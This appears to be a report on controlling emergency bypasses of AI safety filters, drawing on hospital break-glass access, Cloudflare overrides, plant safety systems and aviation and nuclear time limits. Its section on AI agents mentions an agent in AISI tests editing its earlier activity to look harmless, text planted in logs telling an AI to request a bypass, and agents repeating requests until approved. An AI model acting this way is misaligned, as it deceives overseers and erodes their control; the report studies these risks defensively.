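Emergency change approval has the same weakness. A routine software change usually needs a second engineer's review, and some organisations also send it to a change advisory board. For an urgent fix, a smaller panel or a single manager approves the change at short notice, and the engineers finish the paperwork later. These approvers mainly want to know whether the change will work and can be reversed. Switching off a filter is likely to work and easy to reverse, so they could approve it without discussing misuse.

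A company could fix this by adding a safety owner to the incident team, someone who understands what the filter guards against and isn't responsible for restoring service. The safety owner also shouldn't report to the head of the product, who has the most to lose from an outage. They would work alongside the operations lead and could veto changes that weaken the filter, but would have no authority over the rest of the response. The commander could still send users to a fallback model without the safety owner's approval. If the safety owner refused a bypass, the commander could appeal to an executive whom the company had named in advance, and the filter would stay on in the meantime.

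If nobody can reach the safety owner, the filter should normally stay on, so the company needs people on call for this role. If each of them answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, then with one person on call, the incident commander gets no answer in that time in one incident out of ten. With two, this falls to one in a hundred, as long as their missed calls are unrelated. If the outage has also taken down the paging system, both could miss the call for the same reason.

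### One approver, two approvers or approval afterwards

| Who approves | Speed | Protection against error | Protection against coercion | Protection against insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Fast | Depends on that person's judgement | Weak, since an attacker needs to pressure or deceive only one person | Weak |
| Two people | Slower, and impossible if one is unreachable | Good if the second person really checks | Better, unless both answer to the same manager | Good unless they collude |
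| One person, with review afterwards | Fast | Can stop a mistake from being repeated | Weak at the time, though the review may uncover it | Deters people who fear getting caught |

A second approver helps most when they judge the request independently. Suppose each approver wrongly approves 10% of unjustified requests. Two independent approvers would both approve 1% of them. But if the second usually trusts the first, and approves 80% of the unjustified requests the first let through, 8% get past both, which is only slightly better than having one approver.

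*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents that manage cloud systems, warns that people who review every change get tired and start approving changes without properly checking them. In the proposed design, each approver's signature covers one exact change and the evidence for it, so nobody can reuse the approval for something else. Applied to safety filters, this would mean that the safety owner approves "turn off the violence filter for the emergency line" instead of "do whatever is needed".

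Approvers' qualifications matter as well as their number. The US nuclear rule described earlier requires approval from only one person, but that person must be a licensed senior operator.

Waiting for a second approver can also do more harm than it prevents. On the earthquake advice line, the bypass prevented two deaths over two hours and added 0.19. A 15-minute wait would lead to about 0.25 more deaths, which exceeds the expected harm from the entire bypass. For that service, it makes sense to let a trained incident commander act alone and have the safety owner review the decision as soon as possible. For a filter against cyberattacks, the company should require two people to approve a bypass, because nobody can recall an exploit that someone has already obtained by reviewing the decision later. And if a company has decided never to switch off its weapons filter for the public, nobody handling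 the incident should be able to approve doing so.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

An approval rule also has to be hard to get around. On 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its code review process for such changes "was circumvented in this incident".

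This was a change to a prompt, not a filter bypass, but both can be made quickly to a running service without retraining the model, so a company can control them in similar ways.

xAI promised three things, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems missed.

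It was the second such case in about three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that in February an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved change that made Grok briefly censor sources critical of Musk and President Trump. Both explanations come from xAI. If they are accurate, xAI had a review rule that its staff could ignore. A stronger control is to have the production system reject any change that a second person has not approved.

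Publishing the settings would work less well for filters than for prompts. Outsiders who can see a prompt may spot a bad change, but announcing that a filter is off would also let attackers know when to try.

### Break-glass access in Norwegian hospitals

Break-glass access is a prepared emergency route past a normal restriction, logged and reviewed after use. Hospitals normally limit each patient's record to the staff treating that patient, but they allow break-glass access because a doctor may suddenly need the record of someone from another ward. Røstad argues in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that getting the information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

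Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital records system. They found that staff used exceptions to the access rules too often and too widely for these to count as exceptions, and that the log was too big for anyone to audit for misuse.

Later figures come from *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis. Staff at the hospitals it covered could get an exception to the access rules in two ways. The easier one was for ordinary needs that the rules hadn't anticipated, and staff typically just picked a reason from a list. The other was only for real emergencies and required extra steps, such as typing out a reason or entering a password again.

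| Where and when | Uses of the easy route | Uses of the emergency route |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in central Norway, one month (from Røstad's research) | 54,096 | 67 |
| Sørlandet hospital trust, August and September 2013 | 33,397 | 180 |

In the eight hospitals, the easy route accounted for 17% of all record accesses. The two routes served different purposes, so the hurdles alone may not explain why the emergency figures were low. At Sørlandet, the most common reason staff gave for using the easy route was internal control or quality assurance, with 10,031 uses, followed by enquiries from a clinician treating the patient, with 6,733. Both sound like normal work, so the high rate probably reflects access rules that didn't fit the job more than staff abusing the exception.

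The reasons were unreliable. Hystad cites a project at Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, in which a third of the heaviest users didn't consciously choose a reason. Users at Sørlandet complained that the list of reasons often lacked the true one. Someone reviewing the log would therefore struggle to tell legitimate access from snooping.

Norway's rules for the emergency route are an example of approval after the fact. *Fact sheet 14*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, allows authorised staff to give themselves emergency access, but they must document why, and the hospital must follow up each use as a departure from normal procedure. This is feasible for 67 uses a month, which would take less than six hours to review at five minutes each. At the same rate, reviewing all 54,096 uses of the easy route would take about 4,500 hours a month, or roughly 28 full-time staff.

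Making people afraid to use an exception can also backfire. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record it. An incident commander who expects punishment for every bypass might likewise leave a filter on when it is causing deaths.

### Cloudflare's "break glass" comments

Cloudflare has a much lower override rate, even though its override is very easy to use. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the company's system, in which up to seven specialised AI agents check each change an engineer proposes, and a coordinating agent can block it. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change regardless of what the agents found. Engineers did this 288 times across 48,095 proposed changes (0.6%) between 10 March and 9 April 2026.

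One reason is that the system blocks relatively few changes, so most engineers have nothing to override. A single warning on an otherwise clean change doesn't stop it. The share of blocked changes that engineers forced through would be a more useful measure, but Cloudflare doesn't give it. The agents recorded about 7,400 critical findings, the kind that leads to a block. If each had blocked a different change, the 288 overrides would be about 4% of the blocks. The real share could be higher, because one change can have several critical findings.

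An unsigned wiki page, sysdesign-wiki's *Break-glass escape hatch*, claims that the overrides clustered during outages at the companies that supply the AI models. Cloudflare doesn't report any such pattern, only that the override still works during those outages.

### Reading an override rate

A low rate of override use may mean that the filter is rarely wrong, but it can also mean that people don't know about the override, are afraid to use it or have found another way around the filter. Use of the emergency route in Norway looks rare partly because staff had an easier one.

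A high rate of overrides usually means that the normal rules don't fit people's work, in which case the company should change the rules. Until it does, routine overrides will make real emergencies and misuse hard to find in the log.

A rising override rate may mean that the automated system's judgement is getting worse, as sysdesign-wiki suggests, but it may also mean that staff have become used to overriding it or that there are more emergencies. Someone independent could check a random sample of overrides each month to find out which. If most were justified, the filter needs work. If the proportion that were justified is falling, the approvers have become too lenient.

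Cloudflare's 0.6% override rate would be a poor target for filter bypasses. Each Cloudflare override lets through one code change, usually one that a human has seen, while a filter bypass may remove protection from every conversation on a service. A public filter disabled for 0.6% of the year would be off for about 53 hours, more than three times as long as the novices had in Anthropic's virus-planning trial.

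### Should emergency requests go through the normal approval system?

Many organisations keep a few powerful accounts ready so that someone can act immediately in an emergency. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, object that an attacker who steals such an account gets its powers. They would give emergency accounts no power until several people approve a request. The permission would expire automatically, and activating it would immediately alert the security team.

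The white paper comes from a vendor and has no data on how well this works. Its main example is a breach at Microsoft where attackers used an old test account that had accumulated too much access. The breach is good evidence against leaving powerful permissions in place, but the account wasn't kept for emergencies.

He and Yu similarly argue that an emergency override that bypasses the approval system also loses the record of who acted and on what evidence, at a time when people are likely to make mistakes. They would send emergency requests through the same system under stricter conditions, with a narrow scope, short-lived permission and a compulsory check afterwards.

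The approval system may be down during the incident too. In He and Yu's design, the software refuses high-stakes actions if it can't check whether someone has withdrawn the permission, which could make a bypass impossible during a large outage. That is acceptable for a cyber filter if users can switch to a weaker model, but on the earthquake line people could die. He and Yu have tested their design only on a single workstation with simulated actions, so there is no evidence yet of how it would perform in a real outage.

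Cloudflare checks for the "break glass" comment before the AI review starts, so the override works even if the AI agents are down. Engineers still need the code-hosting system to be working to post the comment.

An AI company could also prepare a way to approve a bypass without its usual software. For example, the commander and the safety owner could each hold a physical key that works directly on the machine controlling the filter, and keep a printed copy of each other's phone numbers. Both would still have to agree, and the same limits would apply. Staff would need to practise using the keys with the normal login system switched off, because otherwise they might discover during an outage that the keys depend on it.

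### Can an AI agent ask for its own filter to be switched off?

Companies increasingly use AI agents to investigate incidents, and an agent may be the first to encounter the filter, as Hugging Face's analysis agents were. It should be able to report which task the filter blocked and ask for help. Otherwise it might return an incomplete analysis without anyone knowing why, or try to get around the filter.

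An AI agent that asks for a filter to be disabled shouldn't be able to approve the request, and neither should another agent acting for it. Under the approach described by He and Yu, every agent is an untrusted proposer with no credentials of its own. An agent submits a proposed change, people sign it if the stakes are high, and separate software carries it out. Some actions, such as deleting audit logs, are off limits to agents. That seems the right approach for filters, particularly after the summer of 2026, when one agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

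Human approval offers less protection if the agent requesting the bypass also supplies the evidence for it. The agent might misread a log and report that lives are at risk, and a tired commander might then approve the bypass. An attacker could also plant text in the log telling any AI that reads it to request a bypass. Cloudflare guards against a related trick by removing certain tags that engineers could use in the description of a code change to give instructions to its reviewing agents. Approvers should therefore confirm the emergency through a source the agent doesn't control, such as a phone call to the affected hospital.

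Agents can also repeat a request with almost no effort. If an approver wrongly accepts 2% of unjustified requests, and each decision is independent, an agent that asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.98^50). The company can prevent this by making a refusal final until a person brings new evidence.

The approval step must also be something only a human can do. A typed comment like Cloudflare's is convenient, but an agent working through an engineer's account might be able to post the same words. A physical security key that someone has to touch is harder for an agent to use.

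Restoring a filter needs much less control than disabling one. An agent that notices signs of misuse during a bypass could turn the filter back on immediately and then alert the commander, who would need a new approval to switch it off again. On the earthquake line, where restoring the filter on a false alarm could lead to deaths, the agent should alert the commander before turning it back on.

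## How can the scope be kept narrow, and what should stand in for the filter?

An operator who concludes that a filter is doing serious harm can usually loosen it without removing it for everyone. The table lists eight ways to do this, roughly from least to most exposure. The times apply only if staff have already built and tested the option.

| Option | What it fixes | What it exposes | Time needed |
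|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the previous classifier | Errors from a bad update | Anything that only the update caught | Minutes |
| Send blocked requests to a fallback model | Users left without any answer | Whatever the weaker model will answer | Minutes |
| Have people review blocked requests | A small number of urgent errors | Requests that reviewers wrongly approve | Minutes per request |
| Exempt vetted users | Blocking of known responders | Misuse or theft of their accounts | Minutes if already vetted, otherwise hours or days |
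| Relax one harm category | Errors concentrated in one subject | Harmful requests in that category, from anyone | Minutes |
| Annotate-only mode | All blocking by the filter | Everything the filter would have stopped, but with labels | Minutes |
| Switch off for one product or region | All blocking there | Everything there, including from attackers who move to it | Minutes |
| Switch off everywhere | All blocking by the filter | Everything, for everyone | Minutes |

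Nearly every option takes only minutes to apply once it has been built. Switching the filter off everywhere seems fastest during an incident mainly because it needs the least preparation.

The order can change with the circumstances. For example, putting a whole service into annotate-only mode exposes far more people than switching the filter off for one small product.

### Options that leave the filter on

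Restoring the previous classifier is safe only if the update didn't fix a weakness. If Anthropic had restored Fable 5's old classifier to end the extra false positives on debugging work, the technique Amazon's researchers found would have worked again. The operator should find out what an update was for before undoing it.

Training a corrected classifier takes longer. In 2025, Anthropic could create a classifier for a newly found jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though deploying it sometimes took days. The hurried version also made more mistakes, with the false positive rate on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

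A fallback model helps only if it will answer the people who need it. Anthropic says that when Fable 5 launched, its classifiers sent requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, and the company considered this fallback a far better experience than a refusal. The fallback might have made no difference to Hugging Face's responders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they tried both Claude Opus and Fable and that both blocked the logs, although SC Media notes that Hugging Face didn't name the models.

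An older model can be a better fallback for security work. Anthropic says in its Fable 5 announcement that Claude Opus 4.6 has no blocking cyber safeguards. A security professional quoted by SC Media still uses that model because newer ones increasingly block legitimate analysis. Opus 4.6 might still refuse some requests because of its training. Responders can check for this by giving it logs from an old incident, as the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends testing an open-weight model before an emergency.

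Human review works for a few urgent cases but not when the filter blocks many requests at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, on deliberately difficult examples, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers that its cyber monitor flagged belonged in the restricted categories. A reviewer reading flagged answers of this kind would therefore clear about three out of four.

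But the bad update in an earlier section wrongly blocked 36,000 requests a day, or 1,500 an hour. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 25 reviewers on duty at all times, and a minute isn't long enough to judge an attack log. The operator could instead open the review queue only to hospitals, emergency services and companies that report an attack.

### Drawing a boundary that holds

Operators can relax a filter for one harm category only if it handles categories separately, as Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 can. When Anthropic launched the model, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, gave partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted.

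A boundary between regions is weaker, because an attacker can often make traffic appear to come from somewhere else. If a region normally gets a tenth of the service's harmful requests, switching off its filter leaves about a tenth as many harmful requests unfiltered as switching it off everywhere, but only until attackers elsewhere notice. A boundary between products has the same problem if anyone can sign up for the product without the filter.

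The service also has to be able to check which users a change applies to. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't check nationality. An operator that wants to loosen a filter for hospitals likewise needs a list of hospital accounts before the emergency.

Even a written limit can prove too broad. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Meta temporarily allowed users in several countries to post some calls for violence against Russian soldiers, which its rules would normally prohibit. Leaked guidance, reported by Reuters on 10 March, also permitted some calls for the deaths of Presidents Vladimir Putin of Russia and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus.

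Within days, Meta narrowed the exception. It said the exception applied only in Ukraine and never covered violence against Russians in general, and it prohibited calls for the death of a head of state. Meta changed its speech rules rather than bypassing a filter, but an operator can make the same mistake by approving a broadly worded exception and leaving others to work out its limits.

The approval should therefore state what the exception excludes, and staff should test the exception on sample requests first, because the actual setting may be broader than the description. On the earthquake advice line, the commander might want to allow only descriptions of injuries, but a faulty violence filter can't distinguish these from threats. The operator would have to relax the whole violence category and find another way to catch threats.

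### What a vetted user has to show

Exempting a responder from the filter is often the best option, because it stays on for everyone else. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to OpenAI, the programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026.

| Programme and level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
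|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defence, including malware analysis and incident response | Verification; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defence, including malware analysis and incident response | Identity or business check; login with more than one factor; access keys replaced at least weekly |
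| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development | Evidence of past security work, background checks and company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government |

(Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.)

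None of these levels removes every protection. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. It warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work, and OpenAI says the same about its own safeguards. By default, Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

OpenAI keeps the exemption off by default. A customer's administrator must enable it for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch it on before making a request, so an analyst's ordinary work keeps the full filter. This pattern suits emergencies because the company can finish the slow vetting months ahead and activate the exemption only when it needs to.

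The exemption may not cover the newest model. For example, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, so a defender with Blue access who needs fewer refusals has to use another model. OpenAI was working to change this.

Anthropic quickly widened access to its strongest cyber models. In June 2026, only selected partners could use Mythos 5, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had no clear timeline for a broader programme. By October, individual researchers could apply for Defense Access, which includes the newer Mythos 5.1. Safeguards vary by access level, so those researchers don't get everything an approved penetration tester gets. Still, each expansion gives more people a chance to misuse an exemption or lose control of one.

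In 2025, Anthropic used a more selective process for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers, exempting some users whose legitimate business required it. Staff vetted each one by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. Under its own policy, Anthropic had to show that other controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". These could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and an incident response plan.

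### Did Hugging Face have a verified route?

In July 2026, at least one frontier provider offered responders a verified way around the guardrails, contrary to Diana Kelley's claim that none did. OpenAI's programme had listed malware reverse engineering as a supported use since February. According to Anthropic, an earlier version of its own programme let professionals use its Opus and Sonnet models for legitimate work that the cyber safeguards might interrupt.

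Approval could be fast. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked one morning and whom the company approved three hours later. This is one person's experience, and the newsletter suggests that Anthropic favoured applicants with public security work. Hugging Face could probably have shown similar work.

But Hugging Face couldn't have relied on either programme during the attack. Anthropic's general programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5, and only selected partners had Mythos 5. The programme also required data retention, so Hugging Face would have had to let Anthropic keep logs that mentioned its stolen credentials. A responder working at a weekend couldn't have counted on an answer within three hours.

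The programmes now name incident response as a permitted use, but they aren't designed for someone who applies during an incident. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, down from seven business days in an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, whereas Hugging Face finished its log analysis in hours. Red Team Access has a target of two weeks, and high demand was making reviews take longer than that.

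Many companies hire an outside firm after a break-in, which adds another delay. Under Anthropic's rules, a security firm needs separate approval before its staff can use the programme for clients, which takes about a week. OpenAI lets approved users work on someone else's systems with explicit permission, but they can't share their access with the client. A company choosing an incident response firm should therefore ask which programmes the firm has already joined.

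Providers could close the remaining gap with a short emergency exemption. For example, a company that had verified its business in advance but had never joined a cyber programme could phone the provider and get 24 hours of access to read logs but not run code. The provider would call back on a number it had on file, so an attacker faking an emergency would need to control the company's phone as well as its account.

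### Stolen and broken exemptions

Exempting a company from safety filters while it is under attack is risky because the attacker could gain access to the less restricted model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected credentials. If a victim has an API key (a secret code that lets software use a model) with reduced safeguards, the attacker may find it along with other credentials and use it.

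In 2025, Anthropic listed two ways someone could exploit an exemption, by winning approval dishonestly or by stealing an approved customer's key. It considered both unlikely because it vetted users, monitored how they used the model and paid outside firms to look for leaked keys on sale. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that a bad actor might get through its vetting, or that someone it has banned might return under a new identity.

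Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a thief can use one, but a key stolen at a random moment still works for 3.5 days on average, which is long enough to do a lot of harm. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer accept static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends a system that confirms the identity of the customer's software instead.

OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, only from network addresses that the customer has registered. A stolen key therefore won't work from elsewhere, but an attacker who already controls a machine inside the customer's network can still use it. For this reason, responders should cancel any existing keys with reduced safeguards at the start of an incident and create new ones from a machine the attacker hasn't touched.

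An exemption can also fail when its legitimate holder needs it. OpenAI may suspend access if a user's activity crosses a threshold for suspicious cyber traffic, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. A customer that hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier may lose access for the whole organisation. Submitting thousands of lines of attack code could plausibly trigger a suspension, so the identifiers are worth setting up in advance.

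Even routine account problems could lock a responder out. OpenAI reports that it removed some people's Daybreak Blue access while correcting a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. Someone who loses every sign-in method and uses a recovery key has to wait 48 hours. Changes to an API project's access can take up to 15 minutes. A monthly test with a harmless malware sample would reveal most of these problems before an attack. A second security key costs little and provides a backup way to sign in.

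### How process plants bypass a safety function

When no exemption or narrower option will do, the operator has to find a substitute for the filter. Refineries and chemical plants have a well-developed method for this. They rely on automatic safety functions, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too high, and staff sometimes need to bypass one to test or repair it while the plant keeps running.

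IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, allows a plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. For example, while a technician replaces a pressure sensor, an operator with no other duties might watch a separate gauge, with written orders to close a valve by hand if the pressure reaches a stated limit.

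Plants usually add their own rules, such as bypassing as few functions as possible at once, displaying each bypass in the control room, and requiring a signed permit. An AI company can adapt these practices fairly directly.

| Plant practice | Equivalent for an AI filter |
|---|---|
| Bypass one function at a time | Relax one classifier and leave the others, the offline monitoring and account enforcement running |
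| Write down the substitute protection | Name who will read flagged answers, how often, and what will make them restore the filter |
| Display the bypass | Show it on every on-call screen, including those of the misuse team |
| Require a permit | Record the exact setting, the users affected, the reason and the approvers |

The comparison has two weaknesses. Misuse may rise when a filter is off, whereas bypassing a sensor doesn't raise the pressure in a vessel. The operator should therefore make the bypass visible to staff but hide it from the public. Also, a person watching the gauge can close the valve before the vessel bursts, but someone reading an AI model's answers usually sees them after the user does.

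### The collision at Überlingen

An air accident shows why staff need to know about a bypass. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Technicians were working on their radar system, and the visual warning of a possible collision wasn't available.

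The controller on duty didn't know that no visual warning would appear. He was handling the traffic alone while a colleague rested, and he had to divide his attention between two workstations. If he had known, he might have watched the two aircraft more closely or called his colleague back.

The maintenance had also taken the main telephone system out of service, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. Their call could have replaced the missing warning. Two protections that seemed independent had failed together because of the same night's maintenance.

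The missing warning was only one cause of the accident. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend, while their onboard collision warning system told them to climb. They followed the controller, but the cargo plane was also descending, as its own system had instructed. Even so, the accident is a good argument for telling everyone who relies on a protection when it is off. At an AI company, this includes the people who monitor misuse, who may otherwise assume the filter has already stopped the worst requests.

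The operator should check that the substitute works before the bypass starts. If the operator plans to rely on human reviewers, someone should confirm that the reviewers are receiving flagged texts and can contact the person who restores the filter.

### What can stand in for an AI filter?

**Rate limits** reduce how much one account can get from the model. An earlier section described an attacker with 60 questions saved up for a gap in filtering. If each account can send five requests an hour, that attacker gets ten answers from one account during a two-hour bypass, or all 60 from six accounts. Closing sign-ups stops people from creating extra accounts once they notice the gap, but not from using accounts they already hold or have stolen.

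A limit that low would also make the model useless to a responder with 17,000 attacker events to analyse. The operator can set a higher limit for vetted accounts, but that makes those accounts more valuable to steal.

**Disabling tools** limits what the model can do with a harmful request. A model that can't run code or reach the internet may still explain an exploit, but the user has to carry out the attack themselves. A responder who needs help reading a log loses little without these tools. Cutting off internet access would also have prevented the kind of behaviour AISI saw in its July 2026 tests.

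If the responder does need an agent with tools, a second check can examine each action before the agent takes it. OpenAI advises customers whose agents can take sensitive cyber actions to compare every proposed action with the approved scope and hold doubtful ones for a person to review. If the review system is unavailable, the agent should stop. This last rule matters more during a bypass, because the action check may be the only automated protection left.

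**Live human sampling** means that people read some of the model's answers while the filter is off. How they choose those answers matters a lot. The hypothetical service described at the start gets a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Reviewers who read 480 random conversations a day would find a harmful one about once every three weeks.

In annotate-only mode, reviewers can start with the requests that the classifier scores highest. At the 0.9 threshold in the earlier example, the classifier flags 400 harmless requests and 80 harmful ones each day. Reading those 480 requests takes the same effort as reading the random sample and finds 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The flagged requests average 20 an hour, so with one reviewer on duty at all times, each request could get three minutes.

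This works only if the scores are still accurate, and the operator may be bypassing the filter because they aren't. In that case, the previous version of the classifier can run in the background and supply scores, even if another fault prevents the operator from using it to block requests. Without reliable scores, human review of samples provides very little protection against rare but serious misuse.

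Reviewers can't take back an answer a user has already read. One working exploit may be enough for a cyberattack, so rate limits and human review of sampled answers are poor substitutes for the cyber filter, and disabling tools solves only part of the problem. The operator should usually keep that filter on for the public and exempt only known responders.

The right combination depends on who needs the service. On the earthquake line, the operator could put the violence filter into annotate-only mode, leave the other filters on and disable any tools that callers don't need. It could limit each caller to perhaps 30 messages an hour, which is plenty for first aid but slows down someone trying to extract harmful material in bulk. A reviewer would read the highest-scoring conversations as they happened. Closing sign-ups would be a mistake, because most people who need help after an earthquake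 have never used the service.

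## How long may the filter stay off?

Rate limits, reviewers and disabled tools reduce the harm from a bypass, but some harmful answers will still get through every hour, so the operator also needs a time limit.

A time limit caps the damage if the operator has misjudged the bypass's benefits or harms, and it makes someone check whether the service still needs the bypass. On the earthquake advice line, switching off the filter prevents about one death an hour and causes about 0.1. If those figures hold, the bypass is as worthwhile in its fiftieth hour as in its first. But attackers may notice the gap, more call-takers may arrive, or the operator may have underestimated misuse from the start.

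Airlines and nuclear plants let equipment stay out of service for a limited time. Airlines sort equipment into classes in advance and give each class a fixed number of days. Some nuclear plants can also calculate the limit from how much risk the outage adds.

### Fixed limits for aircraft

A US airline may fly an aircraft with broken equipment if that equipment is on the airline's minimum equipment list, which the airline writes and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) sets out four repair categories.

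| Category | Time allowed for repair | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stated separately for each item | The FAA |
| B | 3 days | The airline once, then only the FAA |
| C | 10 days | The airline once, then only the FAA |
| D | 120 days | The FAA |

If the airline hasn't repaired the item when the time runs out, it can't fly the aircraft. The airline can grant itself an extension no longer than the original period, so a category B item can go unrepaired for at most six days without the FAA's agreement. The airline should tell the FAA within 24 hours of granting itself an extension, and the agency can take away that privilege if the airline abuses it.

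The repair limit for an aircraft fault excludes the day someone records it. If a pilot reports a category B fault, which has a three-day limit, at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until midnight at the end of 29 January, which is 86 hours rather than 72. The extra 14 hours hardly matter for a reading light, but an AI company that sets its limit in hours should start the clock when it turns the filter off.

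An aircraft's minimum equipment list names the equipment that may be out of order at takeoff. Any item related to airworthiness that isn't on the list has to work. An AI company could write a similar list of the filters that staff may bypass, with a maximum time for each. The biological weapons filter wouldn't be on it, so nobody would have to argue during an incident about how long that filter can stay off.

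The FAA also attaches conditions to many items. An aircraft with broken de-icing equipment may still fly if it stays out of icing conditions, and one with a broken landing light may fly by day. Likewise, a time limit on keeping an AI filter off is valid only while the compensating measures the operator assumed are in place. If the earthquake line's filter may stay off for two hours while a reviewer reads the highest-scoring conversations, and the reviewer goes home after one hour, the operator can no longer use the second hour.

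Separate time limits can also be misleading when several safeguards are down at once. The FAA warns airlines that a fault in one system can affect another. An AI company might allow two hours without a violence filter and a day without offline monitoring, but it may have chosen the two-hour limit on the assumption that the monitoring would be running.

The FAA expects an airline that postpones a repair to have a plan for getting the parts and people it needs to meet the deadline. Supervisors should review each postponed repair, including the reason for any delay and the expected completion date. For a filter, this means naming an engineer who is working on the fault and asking for a new estimate of when it will be fixed well before the deadline.

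### How nuclear plants set their limits

The technical specifications of a US nuclear plant give staff a fixed time to restore broken safety equipment. For example, some plants had 72 hours to repair a containment spray train, a set of pumps and pipes that sprays water inside the reactor building to reduce the pressure after an accident. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model License Amendment Request and Safety Evaluation* let them apply to extend this limit to seven days.

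More serious failures get less time. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that a nuclear plant with no working emergency diesel generator must shut down within 12 hours.

A shutdown can happen in steps. At one US reactor, staff had 24 hours to repair a low-pressure safety injection pump, which supplies cooling water after a large leak. If they failed, they had 12 hours to bring the reactor to hot shutdown, where the nuclear reaction has stopped but the system is still hot. If the fault lasted another 48 hours, they had to cool the reactor down. An AI operator can do something similar, for example by moving users to a fallback model first and closing the service only if that doesn't work.

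Fixed times are easy to follow, but they ignore the condition of the rest of the plant. A broken pump matters much more if its backup is also unreliable. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), therefore developed a method for calculating the time from the plant's actual condition. A draft of the NEI guidelines calls the result a "risk-informed completion time" and presents it as an alternative to static limits. The NRC approved the method on 17 May 2007, according to *License Amendment Request for Adoption of TSTF-505, Revision 1*, a template for plants that want to use it. Under that template, a plant can calculate a longer time than its technical specifications would otherwise allow.

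Reactor owners still maintain the scheme. The NRC finished its safety evaluation of a revised version in December 2023. Three months later, the owners' joint task force reported an error in the text it had drafted for plants to adopt, which it corrected by letter (TSTF, 2024).

### Dividing a risk budget by a risk rate

The calculation uses core damage frequency, the chance per year that a large part of the reactor's fuel melts. This frequency rises when equipment is out of service. The Electric Power Research Institute's *CRM Tutorial* (2026), which is training material, multiplies the increase by its duration to get the added probability of core damage.

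If a plant decides in advance how much added probability it will accept, its risk budget, it can turn the formula round:

time allowed = risk budget ÷ added risk per unit of time

Suppose the budget is 1 in 100,000 and a broken pump raises the core damage frequency from 0.00001 to 0.001 a year. The added risk is 0.00099 a year, so the plant can run for 0.00001 ÷ 0.00099 = 0.0101 years, or about 3.7 days.

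Suppose something else breaks after two days and raises the added risk to 0.003 a year. The plant has already used 54% of its risk budget, and the rest will now last about 13 hours instead of 1.7 days. Staff who kept to the original limit of 3.7 days would run far over the budget.

If the added risk is tiny, the formula can give a time limit of months or years. A plant can prevent that by setting a fixed maximum, such as 30 days. This is useful because a very small calculated risk may just mean that the calculation left something out.

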